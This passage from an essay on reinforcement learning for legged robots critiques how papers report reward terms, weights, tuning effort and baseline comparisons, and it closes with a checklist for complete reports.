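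Judgements of motion are also hard to check. Rytz and colleagues sort their hardware tests into safe, partial and unsafe, and define each category. Xing and colleagues report that all five of their Go2 policies learned a structured trot, and support this with plots of the footsteps. It is unclear in both cases who judged the motion, or whether that person knew which method had produced it.

### Can a reader rebuild the reward?

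A weight is hard to use without the formula for the term it multiplies. Rytz and colleagues give velocity tracking a weight of 3, but the effect of that weight also depends on the term's shape and width, which their table doesn't include. Their air-time term has a weight of −6, but without the formula a reader can't tell whether it penalises long steps, short steps or any departure from a set duration.

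The missing control rate causes a similar problem, because readers need it to convert the discount factor's horizon from steps to seconds. A discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps, which is 3.3 seconds at 100 steps per second and 6.7 seconds at 50.

Printed formulas can be wrong as well. If someone copied the reward of Huang and colleagues literally, several terms would encourage the wrong behaviour.

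| Term | What the paper prints | Effect if copied |
|---|---|---|
| Joint speed and joint acceleration | A minus sign in both the formula and the weight | Faster, jerkier joints earn more |
| Foot clearance | Squared distance from the target height, with a weight of +1 | Missing the target earns more |
| Contact force | Penalty on the amount by which a force stays below the maximum | Gentle footfalls cost more than hard ones |
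| Action smoothness | Current action − 2 × last action − the one before | Holding an action steady incurs a penalty |
| Contact timing (two terms) | Exclusive or of planned and measured contact | Stepping at the wrong time earns more |

The simulated TRON1 learned to climb slopes and stairs, so the training code presumably had the right signs. An expert would notice and correct most of these errors. But the table also leaves out the target foot height in the clearance term, the commanded body height and the maximum contact force, and readers can't work out these values from the formulas.

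Released code can answer such questions if it is the version that trained the published policy. Xing and colleagues adapted their 21-term reward from a public Unitree repository but retuned the weights for a different kind of learning algorithm, so the repository shows only where their tuning started. The tables in their paper are a better source, although they omit the widths of the kernel that keeps the joints near their normal posture. Those widths differ between joints and change with the commanded speed.

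The tables also don't show which terms the code multiplies by the time step. Depending on which terms it multiplies, the Go2's penalty for ending an episode early cancels the reward from either 2.5 or 125 steps of perfect linear-velocity tracking.

### What did the tuning cost?

Researchers often report how long one training run takes. Huang and colleagues needed 4 hours, and Rytz and colleagues needed about 34 hours. Kim and colleagues needed about 24 hours to train a first policy that receives the simulator's hidden information, plus 8 hours to train a second policy that imitates the first using only the robot's own sensors.

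The total training time for a method also depends on how many runs came before the published one. Suppose an engineer tries ten sets of weights with three seeds each on one machine. That takes 5 days if each run lasts 4 hours, and more than six weeks if each lasts 34. If the first set works, the engineer needs only three runs, which take 12 hours or just over four days, but the published training time is the same.

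General estimates of tuning time range from two days to several months, which is too wide a range to fill this gap. A log of the runs is much more useful. Kim and colleagues' published record of a nine-run repair fits on one page and includes the settings that failed. Khandelwal and Gupta's log of more than 70 experiments is another exception, although it doesn't mention seeds.

Reports of failed attempts can be useful even without a full log. Xing and colleagues mention in one sentence that their off-policy algorithms did not learn to walk until the reward included a term for forward speed, which PPO didn't need. Knowing this could save days of work for someone switching from PPO, and it adds to the evidence that a reward that works with one algorithm can fail with another.

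### Was the baseline tuned as hard?

Missing tuning records make it hard to judge whether a new method is better than the old one. Xing and colleagues report that setting up the conventional controller their method relies on took less than half a day per experiment, but they give no such figure for retuning the baseline's 21 weights.

Their method then used less torque than the baseline in simulation and had a smaller error in forward velocity, 0.067 against 0.091 m/s. The torque comparison is not quite fair, because none of the baseline's 21 terms penalises torque or energy, while the controller that supplied data for the new method penalises torque. Xing and colleagues link the lower torque to the energy terms in that controller's objective. Adding a torque or energy penalty to the baseline might have closed some of the gap.

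On the real Go2, the baseline policy walked stably but put its feet down hard, although the reward penalizes hard landings with a weight of −0.0002. If forces are in newtons, a 200 N landing reduces the reward by 0.04 points, or 1% of the per-step reward for perfect linear velocity tracking. A larger penalty might have softened the steps or spoiled the gait. Xing and colleagues may have tried one, but they don't report it.

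The other two papers avoid separate tuning by giving every method the same or nearly the same reward. Huang and colleagues compared their method with SLR, which was designed for quadrupeds, and gave SLR reward settings similar to those of their own method. Rytz and colleagues compared six methods using identical weights and a reward taken from PAL, an earlier system by some of the same researchers. Only PAL and the new method walked reliably on the real ANYmal.

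A shared reward suits Rytz and colleagues' question of how to choose the robot designs and motor gains for training, but it doesn't show how well the other methods would have performed with rewards tuned for them. One of them, GenLoco, originally learned by imitating recorded animal motion, so the shared reward changed it considerably. The reward probably isn't the main reason GenLoco failed on ANYmal, because GenLoco also called for motor gains far above the range considered safe for that robot. But separating the two causes would require a run of GenLoco with its own reward.

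Papers could easily show whether a team put equal effort into tuning its own method and the baseline by reporting how many sets of weights it tried for each. If a team tried 40 for its own method and three for the baseline, a reader would learn more about the comparison from those counts than from another decimal place in the results.

### What a complete report would contain

Most of the following would fit in a one-page appendix, and a team that keeps its training logs already has nearly all of it:

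- the formula and weight of every reward term, with units, kernel widths and target values;
- the discount factor, the control rate, the conditions that end an episode, and which terms the code multiplies by the time step;
- any clipping or normalisation of the reward, and any schedule that changes the weights, or a statement that there was none;
- the average contribution of each term once the policy is trained;
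- the source of the starting weights, the number of sets tried, the seeds per set and the hours per run, including abandoned runs;
- the same tuning figures for every baseline;
- the task metrics used to choose between weights, who judged the motion, and whether they knew which policy they were watching;
- the weights before and after any change made because of a hardware test;
- the exact version of the code that trained the published policy.
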